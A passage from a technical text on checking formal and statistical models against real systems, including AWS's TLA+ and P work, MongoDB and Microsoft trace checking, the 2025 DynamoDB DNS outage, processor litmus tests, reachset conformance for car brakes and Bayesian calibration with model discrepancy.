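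Some assumptions are numbers that nobody has measured yet, such as how often a person steps into the vehicle's path. Experts can estimate them, but they differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) sets out a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the organiser already knows.

For every question, each expert gives three values: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the ranges in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the observed proportions are s₁ to s₄, the distance between the two is

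I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where a range with sᵢ = 0 adds nothing. With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For large N, this is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. A second score, for information, is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organiser can exclude anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum.

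Suppose three people answer ten test questions about incidents at the company's other warehouses. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Expert | True values in each range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 80% |
| Vehicle designer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | under 1% |
| Shift supervisor | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 19% |

The designer gave narrow ranges, and six of the ten true values fell outside them. The supervisor's ranges contained all ten but were too wide to be very useful. The organiser then asks how likely it is that people will step out within 1.5 m of the vehicle more than ten times a year. The safety officer says 40%, the designer 2% and the supervisor 50%. Equal weights would give 31%, and Cooke's weights give 42%, mainly because the designer's confident answer now gets almost no weight.

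The method has a longer record than most ways of combining opinions. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated the weights from some of the test questions in each of 33 studies and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies. If the two were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

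Earlier, in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen had left out one test question at a time in 14 studies, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in only nine. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Cooke replied that leaving out single questions unfairly disadvantages his weights. The later result is stronger because it covers more studies, but Cooke co-wrote that paper. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for a team that can't find good test questions.

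Finding good test questions is often the hardest part, because someone who knows last year's accident figures may be no better at predicting how workers will behave around an unfamiliar machine. With only ten questions, one or two lucky answers can also change the experts' weights considerably. And if all three experts are wrong about workers in the same direction, no weighting of their answers will correct the error. Filming the aisle for a month would cost little and could replace much of the guesswork.

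## Comparing a model with running software at Amazon and elsewhere

Recording what a program does is much easier than filming a warehouse aisle for a month. In conformance checking, engineers have the program log its actions and then test whether the formal model allows the logged behaviour. The best-documented attempts come from companies that run large databases and cloud services.

### What Amazon's engineers modelled

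Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage. Its services keep copies of data on many machines, and the copies must agree even when some machines crash or lose messages. Since 2011, AWS engineers have described parts of these systems in TLA+, a specification language designed by Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ model has variables, such as which machine is the leader, and actions, which define when and how the variables may change. TLC is the usual model checker for TLA+.

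Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, described this work, and a magazine version followed in 2015. By then seven teams had used TLA+ on ten systems. The engineers gave results for six components, some of which they wrote in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+:

| Component | Lines of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage): network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
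| S3: moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database): replication and membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks): volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | None found, one missed |
| Lock manager: replication | 318 | 1 bug |

One of the DynamoDB bugs could lose customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it, and the shortest trace that led to it had 35 steps. TLC missed the bug in the lock manager because nobody had set it to check that requests eventually succeed.

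The engineers also had to state what they assumed about the environment, for example that a process keeps its local state unless it restarts. Someone who knows the hardware can challenge an assumption like that.

Many programmers found TLA+ hard to learn. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language for describing a system as state machines that send each other messages. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* reports that the S3 team used P to redesign the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and removed several design bugs before launch.

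### What a checked design leaves open

When engineers heard about TLA+, they usually asked how anyone knew that the code implemented the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we don't". TLC, the TLA+ model checker, checks only the model, so it cannot detect when a programmer misreads the model or later changes the code without consulting the model.

Engineers call this gradual divergence drift. *TLA+ at AWS* (Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche, 2023) reports more than 100 TLA+ models in Amazon's code repositories. Typically, an engineer with a hard problem had learned the language, written a model, repaired the protocol and moved on. The paper lists preventing drift and checking conformance among the weaknesses of TLA+.

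Code that follows its design exactly can still fail in ways the model leaves out. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. After a short pause, clients give up waiting and send each request three times. The server then receives 2,400 requests a second and wastes much of its capacity on answers that nobody is waiting for, so the overload continues after the pause ends. Newcombe and colleagues wrote that formal specification was not good for this kind of slowdown, because they knew of no feasible way to model a real system that would predict it.

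DynamoDB had such a failure in September 2015, a few months after the magazine version appeared. A brief network disruption left an internal service overloaded. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015), the outage affected Netflix, Airbnb and many other sites over six to eight hours.

### Checking a log against a model

Suppose two warehouse vehicles, A and B, share a narrow aisle, and a server gives out a single electronic pass. The model records who holds the pass and which vehicles are in the aisle. It has four actions:

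- **Grant.** The server may give the pass to a vehicle if nobody holds it.
- **Enter.** A vehicle may enter the aisle if it holds the pass.
- **Leave.** A vehicle in the aisle may leave it.
- **Return.** A vehicle may return the pass if it holds it and is outside the aisle.

This model has only five reachable states, and in none of them are both vehicles in the aisle. To find out whether the real system behaves the same way, the engineers take these steps:

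1. **Choose the events.** They pick moments in the program that correspond to actions in the model. Messages are usually easier to record than the internal state of a program that does many things at once.
2. **Log them in a reliable order.** Clocks on different machines disagree, so a test may need to run everything on one clock. Otherwise each message can carry a counter that shows which event came first.
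3. **Map the log to the model.** If the program stores "0" when the pass is free, somebody has to write down that "0" means "nobody holds the pass".
4. **Ask whether the model allows the trace.** The checker begins in the model's initial state and looks for an allowed action that matches each line.
5. **Explain any mismatch.** The code, the model or the mapping may be wrong.

Here is a log with five events:

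| Time | Event | Does the model allow it? | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:01.12 | Server grants the pass to A | Yes | A holds the pass, aisle empty |
| 10:00:02.30 | A enters | Yes | A holds the pass and is in the aisle |
| 10:00:09.85 | A returns the pass | No, because A is still in the aisle | None |
| 10:00:09.87 | Server grants the pass to B | Not checked | |
| 10:00:09.90 | A leaves | Not checked | |

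The code is wrong if A returns the pass as soon as its front wheels cross the exit line, since B could then drive into the part still inside. The mapping is wrong if A really left first, but a door sensor whose clock runs 0.1 seconds fast recorded the exit. The model is wrong if the designers meant A to hand over the pass in the wide bay at the end of the aisle. In that case, the engineers should add the bay to the model and run TLC again to check whether the looser rule allows a collision somewhere else. They can't determine from the log which explanation is true, so they need someone who knows the vehicles and the building.

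Missing log entries make the check weaker. Let T be the set of behaviours consistent with the log and S the set of behaviours the model allows. The trace passes if

T ∩ S ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one behaviour belongs to both. With the complete log above, T contains a single behaviour and the model forbids it. If nobody had logged when vehicles enter and leave, the log would show only that A received the pass, A returned it and B received it. The model allows this, because A could have left the aisle before returning the pass. The same fault would pass the check.

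### Generating tests from the model

Engineers can also start from the model. A program picks a path through the model's states, such as "A gets the pass, enters, leaves and returns it, then B gets it", and writes a test that tries to take the real system along that path. The test fails if the system can't follow the path or ends in a different state from the model.

Trace checking can show that the code does something the model forbids, while generated tests can show that the code fails to do something the model allows. A server that never gives the pass to B would satisfy every trace check but fail the test just described.

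To run such a test, engineers must control every choice the system makes, including the order in which messages arrive. This is practical for a small piece of code with clear inputs and outputs, but much harder for a group of servers that may elect a new leader at any moment.

### MongoDB's two attempts

The database company MongoDB tried both methods, and Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (2020), in *eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, reported one failure and one success.

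Two engineers tried trace checking on the main database, in which one server leads and the others copy its data. They used an existing 345-line TLA+ model of how servers learn which writes a majority has copied. To log a consistent state, the program had to read several variables at one moment while other parts of it were changing them. The engineers took about a month to solve that problem. With logging switched on, 423 handwritten tests produced 42,262 events, but 120 tests failed because they were incompatible with the logging. The engineers managed to check five handwritten tests and one randomised test, and only one handwritten test passed.

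Most of the mismatches came from deliberate simplifications. The model assumed there was never more than one leader, while real servers can briefly have two. It also had a single election number that every server knew at once, although in practice servers learn a new number at different times.

One mismatch was a real fault in the code, which counted copies held by a server that was still joining the group, even though that server could lose them. The team already knew about the fault and had modelled the intended behaviour instead. The fault stopped the check four steps into the randomised test's trace, leaving 2,683 steps unchecked.

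For each mismatch, the engineers could repair the code, avoid the behaviour in tests, change the model, or edit the log to look correct. They edited the log in several cases and worried that a mistake in the editing script could hide a real bug. They also added or changed 252 lines of the model. The number of states rose from 42,034 to 371,368, and the time to check them rose from 2 seconds to 14 minutes. They stopped after ten weeks because a second model would have needed nearly as much work.

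In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis (2025) writes that the traces never matched, which is slightly worse than the actual result. He still thinks the method is worthwhile. If he started again, he would make the model and code agree from the beginning, fix each discrepancy immediately, and model network messages, which are easy to log.

The success came from software that let phones edit data offline and merge their changes later. MongoDB was rewriting the server part in Go, while the phones kept the older C++ code, and both had to resolve conflicting edits identically. Max Hirschhorn spent two weeks translating the 21 most complex merge rules from C++ into TLA+. TLC crashed on a case where one user swapped two items in a list and another moved one. The cause was an endless loop that was also in the C++ code, where years of randomised testing had missed it.

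Hirschhorn then generated a test for every way that three users could each make one edit to a three-item list. The team compared how many of the 86 branches (points where the code chooses between alternatives) each kind of test reached:

| Tests | Branches reached |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 (21%) |
| About 8 million runs with random inputs | 79 (92%) |
| 4,913 tests generated from the model | 86 (100%) |

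The C++ code passed all the generated tests, and the project took one engineer four weeks. Since Hirschhorn had copied the model from that code, this result mainly shows that he copied it accurately. The tests were more valuable for the new Go version, which other people were writing. The tests couldn't show that the merge rules were what users wanted. As Davis and colleagues point out, rules that emptied every list would also leave all users with identical data.

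MongoDB has since used the method again. In *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB*, Schultz and Demirbas (2025) generated tests from a new model of the database's storage layer and ran them against the real storage engine.

### Six bugs at Microsoft

Microsoft succeeded with trace checking in a situation much like MongoDB's, where the code was several years older than the model. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a platform for services such as tamper-proof ledgers. Its servers must agree on a single list of transactions. They use a modified version of Raft, a published method for reaching such agreement. Nobody had proved the modified version correct.

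*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team connected a TLA+ model to the framework's C++ code. The team already had a test program that ran all the servers in a fixed order on one clock, so adding the logging took about a day. Getting most traces to match the model took two engineer-months, including improvements to the model checker, TLC. The improved TLC could fill in unlogged events and stop at the first behaviour that fitted a trace. For a second, simpler model, this cut the time to check one trace from about an hour to less than a second.

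The team found six serious bugs. Five could make servers disagree or lose committed data, and one could stop the system permanently. The team found three of the six through trace checking and the others through model checking, simulation and close comparison of the code with the model.

One fault first appeared as a small mismatch between the model and the code. The leader records how much data each server has copied. In the model, this number stayed the same when a server rejected a message, but in the code it could fall. The team changed one line of the model to match the code. A simulation of the new model then found a sequence of 34 states in which the leader wrongly treated data as safely committed. A test based on that sequence reproduced the fault in the real program.

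An existing test had already triggered another of the bugs, in which a server could discard committed data, but the test passed because it checked too little. Trace checking exposed the bug by comparing every logged step with the model.

A third bug had been in the production code without causing harm. After a change of membership, servers counted votes from the old and new groups together instead of requiring a majority in each. This could produce two leaders at once. It never did, because the operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time, a habit that nobody had listed as an assumption.

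Checking the model also raised the question of whether users can accept out-of-date answers to reads, which a server can give in rare cases when it hasn't yet detected that it has lost the leadership. The team decided that this was acceptable for most applications and planned to explain it more clearly to developers building on CCF, who would have to judge whether it is acceptable for their own services.

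Tests of the code still reach only a small part of the model's states. Howard and colleagues explored about 100 million states of the model, orders of magnitude more than their tests reached.

### Running the model beside the code

If a model can run as a program, engineers can give it and the production code the same inputs and compare the answers, which is called differential testing. The developers of Cedar, an AWS language for rules about who may do what, do this every day. According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), they wrote a 1,673-line model in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. The production code is 15,693 lines of Rust.

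| Method | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Building the Lean model and proving properties of it | 4 | The checker that looks for errors in rules |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | 6 in deciding requests, 4 in the checker |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 | 8 in reading and formatting rules, 3 in the checker |

These counts don't show that testing is better than proof, because the proofs covered a short model, whereas the tests covered much longer code, including parts with no model. One of the four bugs found by proof could have kept the checker running forever, and the team thinks it would have been hard to find by testing. The team also found a fault in an outside package for reading internet addresses when comparing the two programs, and then replaced the package.

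If a program generates test rules and requests independently, most of the rules refer to things that don't exist, so the tests mainly trigger error messages. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore generate data, rules and requests that fit together, and let some rules contain errors.

Amazon's engineers compare ShardStore, a part of S3's storage system with more than 40,000 lines of Rust, with a much simpler model that only records which value belongs to which key. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical random test, which stores a value, cleans up unused space and deletes the value, comparing the stored contents with the model's along the way. Cleaning up should not change anything a user can see. The Stack reports that the team prevented 16 problems from reaching production, including some in recovery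 after crashes.

People who weren't formal methods experts wrote about 20% of ShardStore's model code, and a third of the engineers had written new models or checks. This is encouraging for validation because the people who know the storage system best can correct the model themselves.

AWS can also check systems that customers are already using. In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks logs from tests or production against the P model afterwards. Production logs include conditions that testers may never have imagined. But by the time PObserve finds a violation in those logs, it may already have affected customers. Brooker and Desai give no bug counts for PObserve, so it is hard to compare with the others.

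### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB because its entry in DNS, the internet's directory of network addresses, had become empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that two kinds of program maintained the entry. A planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three enactors, in separate data centres, each tried to apply the latest plan, so that the system would keep working if one failed.

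The entry became empty through this sequence:

1. An enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it. It then had to wait unusually long for its turn to make updates.
2. The planner produced many newer plans, and a second enactor applied one of them.
3. The first enactor finally applied its old plan over the newer one. It didn't repeat its check.
4. The second enactor ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that was now in force.

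The system should have recovered when the next plan arrived, but it couldn't apply any more plans. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a conference talk (machine-made transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Every update had to save a link to the previous plan so that operators could go back to it, and the code couldn't handle a previous plan that no longer existed. Engineers had to repair the entry by hand. Customers could connect again almost three hours after the failure began.

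AWS had formally modelled parts of DynamoDB, but not its DNS automation. In the mailing-list thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (2025), Markus Kuppe quotes a 2022 Amazon paper in which engineers add new features to the TLA+ model of the replication protocol and check them before release.

After the outage, the team built a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments. According to Craig Howard, the model showed that the original design was correct. Over time, the code had departed from the design in small details, which introduced the race, a fault that depends on the order of events. Howard concluded that a model written at the beginning wouldn't necessarily have prevented the outage.

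The team then asked Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare the model with the code that had been running that day. Some of the differences it reported were harmless simplifications. For example, the model had a fixed list of plans, while the real planner produces them continuously. Other differences had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code and repeated the comparison. They had a validated fix by 22 October, and it was running in every region by 28 October.

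Craig Howard's account is the best available, but he doesn't say which changes introduced the race, so outsiders can't check that part. An AI assistant's comparison is also weaker evidence than a proof, because it may miss some differences.

A model of the DNS system could easily have missed the race, even after the code had changed. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas built a model from public information about the outage. In his first version, an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step, so the race could not occur. When he split this into three steps, the model checker found the race. Reviewers of such a model should ask the programmers what else can happen between two operations that the model treats as one step.

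Checking traces from ordinary days would probably have missed the race too. The team knew that an enactor could briefly install a slightly old plan and considered this harmless, so a faithful model would have allowed it. The danger arose only when an enactor fell so far behind that the clean-up would delete its plan. If that happened once in 10 million updates (an invented figure), a log of a million updates would have about a 10% chance of including it. A test that deliberately delayed one enactor would have been much more likely to trigger it.

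### Keeping the model and the code together

If AWS had modelled the original DNS design and then stopped using the model, the successful check would have become misleading as soon as the code changed. Some teams avoid this by automatically repeating the comparison between model and code. Microsoft runs trace checking in its routine tests of changes to CCF, and the Cedar team compares its model with every supported version of the code for six hours a day.

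The comparison also has to cover the code used in production. At first, CCF's test program and model both simplified the process for removing servers in the same way, so their traces could match even though both differed from the production system. After the team made both more realistic, a simulation showed that a retiring server could stop responding too early and leave the others unable to continue.

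Someone should be responsible for resolving each mismatch between the model and the software, just as someone is responsible for each entry in an assumption register. At Microsoft, the modellers often had to ask CCF's engineers which behaviour was intended. At MongoDB, the engineers admitted that they had chosen whether to fix the model, the code or the log based on "estimates and speculation". A short record of each decision would let a later reviewer see whether a trace passes because the program was repaired or because the log was edited.

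### The overload after the repair

DynamoDB's directory entry was correct again by 2:25 a.m., but customers still couldn't start new virtual servers. The system that manages AWS's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each one that it must renew regularly, and many of these leases had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no prepared procedure for it. They limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

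Newcombe and colleagues had said they could not predict this kind of failure with formal specification. Each attempt to renew a lease could have followed the rules exactly, so comparing the log with a model of those rules might have found nothing wrong.

Brooker and Desai count such failures among the most important causes of cloud outages. AWS now studies them with simulations that run many random sequences of requests, delays and failures, sometimes reusing TLA+ and P models. The tools are still at an early stage, and modelling a system's stability still takes a lot of effort. The simulations need realistic numbers, such as how long a request takes and how soon clients try again, and engineers can get those only by measuring the real system.

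## Comparing a model with physical measurements

A program can log its own actions, but engineers have to measure a chip or a brake from the outside. Processors are the easiest to start with, because their results are exact numbers and engineers can repeat an experiment billions of times.

### Running small programs on real chips

Most modern processors have several cores that share one memory. To save time, a core may carry out its memory accesses in a different order from the program's, which can sometimes change the values another core reads. A memory model defines which results are possible. Proving anything about an operating system or a database running on several cores requires a memory model, which belongs in W.

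In *Herding cats*, Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig (2013) compared their memory model with physical chips, because manufacturers keep the chips' designs confidential. They used litmus tests. A litmus test is a tiny program with a known starting state and one final result to watch for. In one test, a memory location x starts at 0. Core A writes 1 to x, and core B reads x twice. B may read 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. The model forbids 1 followed by 0, because B would have read the new value and then the old one.

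The researchers' software generated thousands of such tests and ran them on three generations of IBM's Power processors and on nine Arm-based chips from Nvidia, Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung. They began with nearly the same model for both designs:

| | Power | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 8,117 | 9,761 |
| The model forbids the result, but a chip produced it | 0 | 1,500 |
| The model allows the result, but no chip produced it | 1,182 | 1,820 |

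A result in the last row can be harmless, because IBM's architects deliberately allow some behaviours that no Power chip shows yet, so that future chips can. A proof that takes these behaviours into account will still hold for those chips. But a result in the middle row means that either the model or the chip is wrong, and the test can't show which.

Alglave and colleagues needed Arm's processor designers to tell them which unexpected results were bugs and which were allowed. Every Arm chip they tested sometimes read 1 and then 0, in about 10 million of 95 billion runs of the simplest test. Arm acknowledged this as a bug in one family of its cores. In another test, one core writes a message and then raises a flag, while a second core checks the flag and then reads the message. With some extra accesses to the flag in between, one type of Qualcomm chip occasionally read the raised flag but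 the old message. Arm's designers said they wanted to allow this, so the researchers removed a rule from the model about the order in which a core completes accesses to the same location. After they also set aside the known bug, the number of contradictions fell from 1,500 to 31.

The researchers suspected that the remaining 31 were more chip bugs, but Arm hadn't yet confirmed this. One appeared only nine times in 17 billion runs, so a test of a million runs would have had about a 0.05% chance of catching it. The researchers also wondered whether only chips with the bug Arm had acknowledged could show the behaviour its designers wanted. If so, the experts' two rulings would be hard to reconcile. The team didn't present its Arm model as final.

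The history of the Power models shows why both measurements and experts are necessary. In 2011 Sarkar and colleagues built a model with the help of an IBM designer, but it forbade behaviours that Power chips turned out to have. An earlier model, which Alglave and colleagues built from extensive testing, appeared to agree with the chips but contradicted what IBM's architects intended. A programmer relying on it could therefore have expected too much or too little from the next processor.

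### Testing the manufacturer's own specification

Arm also made its official specification executable. Alastair Reid, who worked there, described the five-year project in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (2016). The company now generates the executable version from the same material as its printed manuals. Engineers could run it on the tests Arm already used to check processors, and correct it where the results differed.

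For *Who Guards the Guards?* (2017), Reid wrote a second, higher-level description of one Arm design in a form that processor designers could review without knowing formal methods. He then automatically checked the two descriptions against each other and found 12 bugs in a specification that Arm had already tested extensively. Two of the bugs affected security, and Arm fixed all 12.

An executable model also makes it easier to test new hardware. CHERI is a processor design that attaches limits to every memory address, so that a program can't use an address to reach memory outside its limits. In *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues report that the CHERI team first described its instructions in prose and had to work out the correct result of every hardware test by hand. With an executable model, a computer could generate the tests and the expected results.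 Researchers and engineers without a background in formal methods could write and maintain the model.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues proved that the design of a small CHERI processor from Microsoft agrees with its model. In the process, they found about 30 bugs in the design, including four that broke the central rule that a program can't increase its own permissions. Their proof compares the model with the design files, not a manufactured chip, so it can't detect manufacturing defects or the effects of a low supply voltage.

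### When measurements never match exactly

Two measurements of the same brake will differ slightly, and neither will match the model's prediction exactly. *Model Validation and Prediction* (National Academies Press) therefore defines validation as checking whether the real quantity is close enough to the prediction for the model's intended use.

For proofs, a model can predict a set of possible values instead of a single one. Engineers call this the reachable set. Suppose that y is what they measure in test m at time k, and that Y is the set the model predicts for that moment. The model passes if

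y_k^(m) ∈ Y_k^(m) for every test m and every time k.

In practice, reachset conformance requires every measured trajectory to stay inside the model's predicted set from beginning to end. The full definition is stricter because the set must contain everything the real system could do. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that engineers can check containment for recorded trajectories but can't prove it in general.

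If the system conforms to the model in the full sense, safety proofs about the model also hold for the system. The real value is always in the predicted set, so if a proof shows that no value in that set is dangerous, the real value is never dangerous.

Consider the warehouse vehicle again. Suppose its model allows any constant braking rate from 1.9 to 2.1 m/s². Half a second after the brakes start to work at full speed, the model predicts a speed between 0.95 and 1.05 m/s. A reading of 1.00 m/s would be inside this range, while an accurate reading of 1.10 m/s would refute the model. The team can repair the model by widening the range of braking rates, but the proof then has to cover every rate in the new range. The table includes the 0.4 m that the vehicle travels before it begins to brake:

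| Braking rate in the model (m/s²) | Predicted speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Longest stop (m) | Does the 1.5 m proof succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | Yes |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.45 | Yes |
| 1.7 to 2.3 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 1.58 | No |
| 1.25 to 2.3 | 0.85 to 1.38 | 2.00 | No |

Widening the range makes the model safer to rely on, because fewer real stops fall outside it. A model that allowed any braking rate would never be wrong, but nobody could prove anything useful from it.

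When the proof fails, the team can take more precise measurements and perhaps justify a narrower range. It can also change the machine, for example by limiting its speed. If the brakes might slow the vehicle at only 1.25 m/s², as on the wet floor, a speed limit of 1.7 m/s reduces the longest stopping distance to just under 1.5 m. The proof then succeeds with the widest range in the table, but deliveries are slower.

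In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) automated the search for a suitable range. The engineers supply an ordinary model, a set of recorded trajectories and a list of places where the model could be uncertain, such as a motor's force or a sensor's reading. The program calculates how much uncertainty to add at each place so that the model covers every recording and the predicted sets stay as small as possible. The engineers keep the model's original equations, so an expert can still recognise the physics in them.

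Reachset conformance is too weak for some requirements that relate a system's state at one moment to its state at another. Suppose a disturbance pushes a hanging pendulum slightly to the left or right, and the pendulum is still on that side at the next measurement. The predicted set at both moments is "left or right". A trajectory that goes from left to right lies within both sets, although the real pendulum never does this. The sets are therefore enough to prove that the pendulum never reaches a wall, but not that a pendulum on the left now will be on the left at the next measurement.

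For a requirement like that, engineers need trace conformance, which requires the model to be able to reproduce each measured trajectory as a whole. In experiments by Lützow and colleagues on a simulated pendulum, a simulated drone and data from an industrial robot, models fitted only for reachset conformance could not fully reproduce any of the new trajectories.

### A car brake in eight tests

*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) applies reachset conformance to a real car brake on a test bench. The bench repeatedly spun the brake up to the equivalent of 100 km/h and applied it, while sensors recorded the pressure and braking torque. The eight tests differed in temperature and surface condition. In two, the engineers sprayed the brake with water, either during the recorded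 stop or while preparing for it. For another, they wetted the disc and stored it for several days so that it corroded.

An ordinary model with one best value for each parameter fitted any single test well but not all the conditions at once. The researchers then used six of the tests to calculate a predicted set. The set necessarily enclosed those six, but it also enclosed the two tests they had held back.

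Both held-back tests used a dry brake, so that success doesn't show whether the model would cover a new test on a wet or corroded one. All eight tests also used the same disc, pads and pressure command, which limits the result further. The researchers say a useful guarantee would need many more tests.

Their own formula shows how many more. If engineers adjust p widths to fit n tests, and a new test comes from the same mix of conditions, the probability that the set covers the new test is, on average, at least

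1 − p/(n + 1).

With six widths and six tests, the guaranteed average coverage is 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The team would need 119 tests to raise it to 95%. The real coverage may be much higher than 14%, but six tests are too few to establish that.

The researchers also doubled one setting in the software that controls the brake pressure. In a new test, the pressure rose faster than before and was outside the old set for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They widened the set to include the new measurement. Because they used that test to build the new set, the set needs further tests before anyone can trust it. If a team has to judge a design change before it can measure anything, the researchers suggest widening the set by a margin based on engineering judgement, though they say this gives no statistical guarantee.

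### Fitting numbers to a model with the wrong form

Many models contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the friction inside a gearbox. Calibration means setting these numbers from measurements and stating how uncertain they are. It can go badly wrong if the model's equations leave something out.

In Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, the statisticians proposed a way to allow for this. In the notation of O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, it is

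z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here z is the observation, x describes the conditions of the test, and θ is the unknown number. The model's output is η(x, θ), and ε is random measurement noise. The term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even when θ has its best value, because the form of the model is wrong. Averaging many measurements reduces the effect of the noise but not the discrepancy.

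*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) demonstrates the problem using a machine that turns effort x into work. In the model, work equals βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below 0.65x as the effort grows. At an effort of 2, the model with the true β predicts 1.30, but the machine delivers about 1.18.

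Suppose engineers forget about δ and fit the best straight line. O'Hagan gives these estimates of β, with their stated uncertainty (one standard deviation):

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 ± 0 | 0.529 ± 0 |

Taking more measurements makes the engineers more confident in a wrong estimate. With 91 measurements at the higher efforts, the estimate is about 17 standard deviations from the true value. The two columns also give different values of β, which is a sign that the form of the model is wrong, because β would otherwise be the same wherever the engineers measured it.

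Predictions outside the measured range can be even worse. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium first warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Engineers who fit a slightly wrong model to 91 early measurements would predict a maximum temperature of about 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.55, but the real maximum is 12.2.

Including δ in the calculation only partly helps. If the statisticians assume only that δ is a smooth curve, they predict the machine's output well at efforts within the measured range. The estimate of β becomes much less certain, as it should, but it still misses 0.65. More measurements can't fix this, because many combinations of β and δ fit equally well. At an effort of 2, a β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.118 gives the observed 1.182, and so does a β of 0.55 with a discrepancy of +0.082.

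Someone who knows machines can rule out many of these combinations. A machine loses no work at zero effort, and it loses more to friction as effort increases. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan expressed this by requiring the curve δ to be zero and flat at an effort of 0, and to slope downward at 0.5 and 1.5. With these conditions, they recovered the true efficiency. The expert needed to know only which way the model was wrong, not β or the friction formula.

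Experts don't always have such knowledge about a complicated model, and one who is wrong about the direction of the error would push the estimate further from the truth. The team can at least check the data for a discrepancy. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends including a discrepancy when the differences between measurements and predictions form a smooth pattern as the test conditions change, rather than scattering at random as they would with pure noise.

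The warehouse vehicle could have such a discrepancy. Suppose its brakes take 0.1 seconds to grip after the controller's command, and then slow it at 2 m/s². The model leaves out this delay. From 1 m/s the vehicle needs 0.35 m to stop, so an engineer who fits the formula v²/2a gets a braking rate of 1.43 m/s². From 2 m/s it needs 1.2 m, which gives 1.67 m/s². The fitted rate changes with speed because the formula has no term for the delay, and a brake engineer would probably recognise the cause.

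Because of the delay, the warehouse manager should also measure the whole distance the vehicle travels from the braking command to standstill, starting at full speed. A laboratory that tests the brake alone, after it has gripped, would correctly report 2 m/s², which is above the 1.82 m/s² that the stopping proof needs. But the whole stop takes 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. A braking rate of 1.82 m/s² in the proof corresponds to a stopping distance of 1.1 m, which must include any distance travelled during the delay.

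### What 59 good stops establish

Suppose the team makes 59 such stops on a dry floor and the vehicle always stops within 1.1 m. If only 95% of stops under these conditions were that short, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

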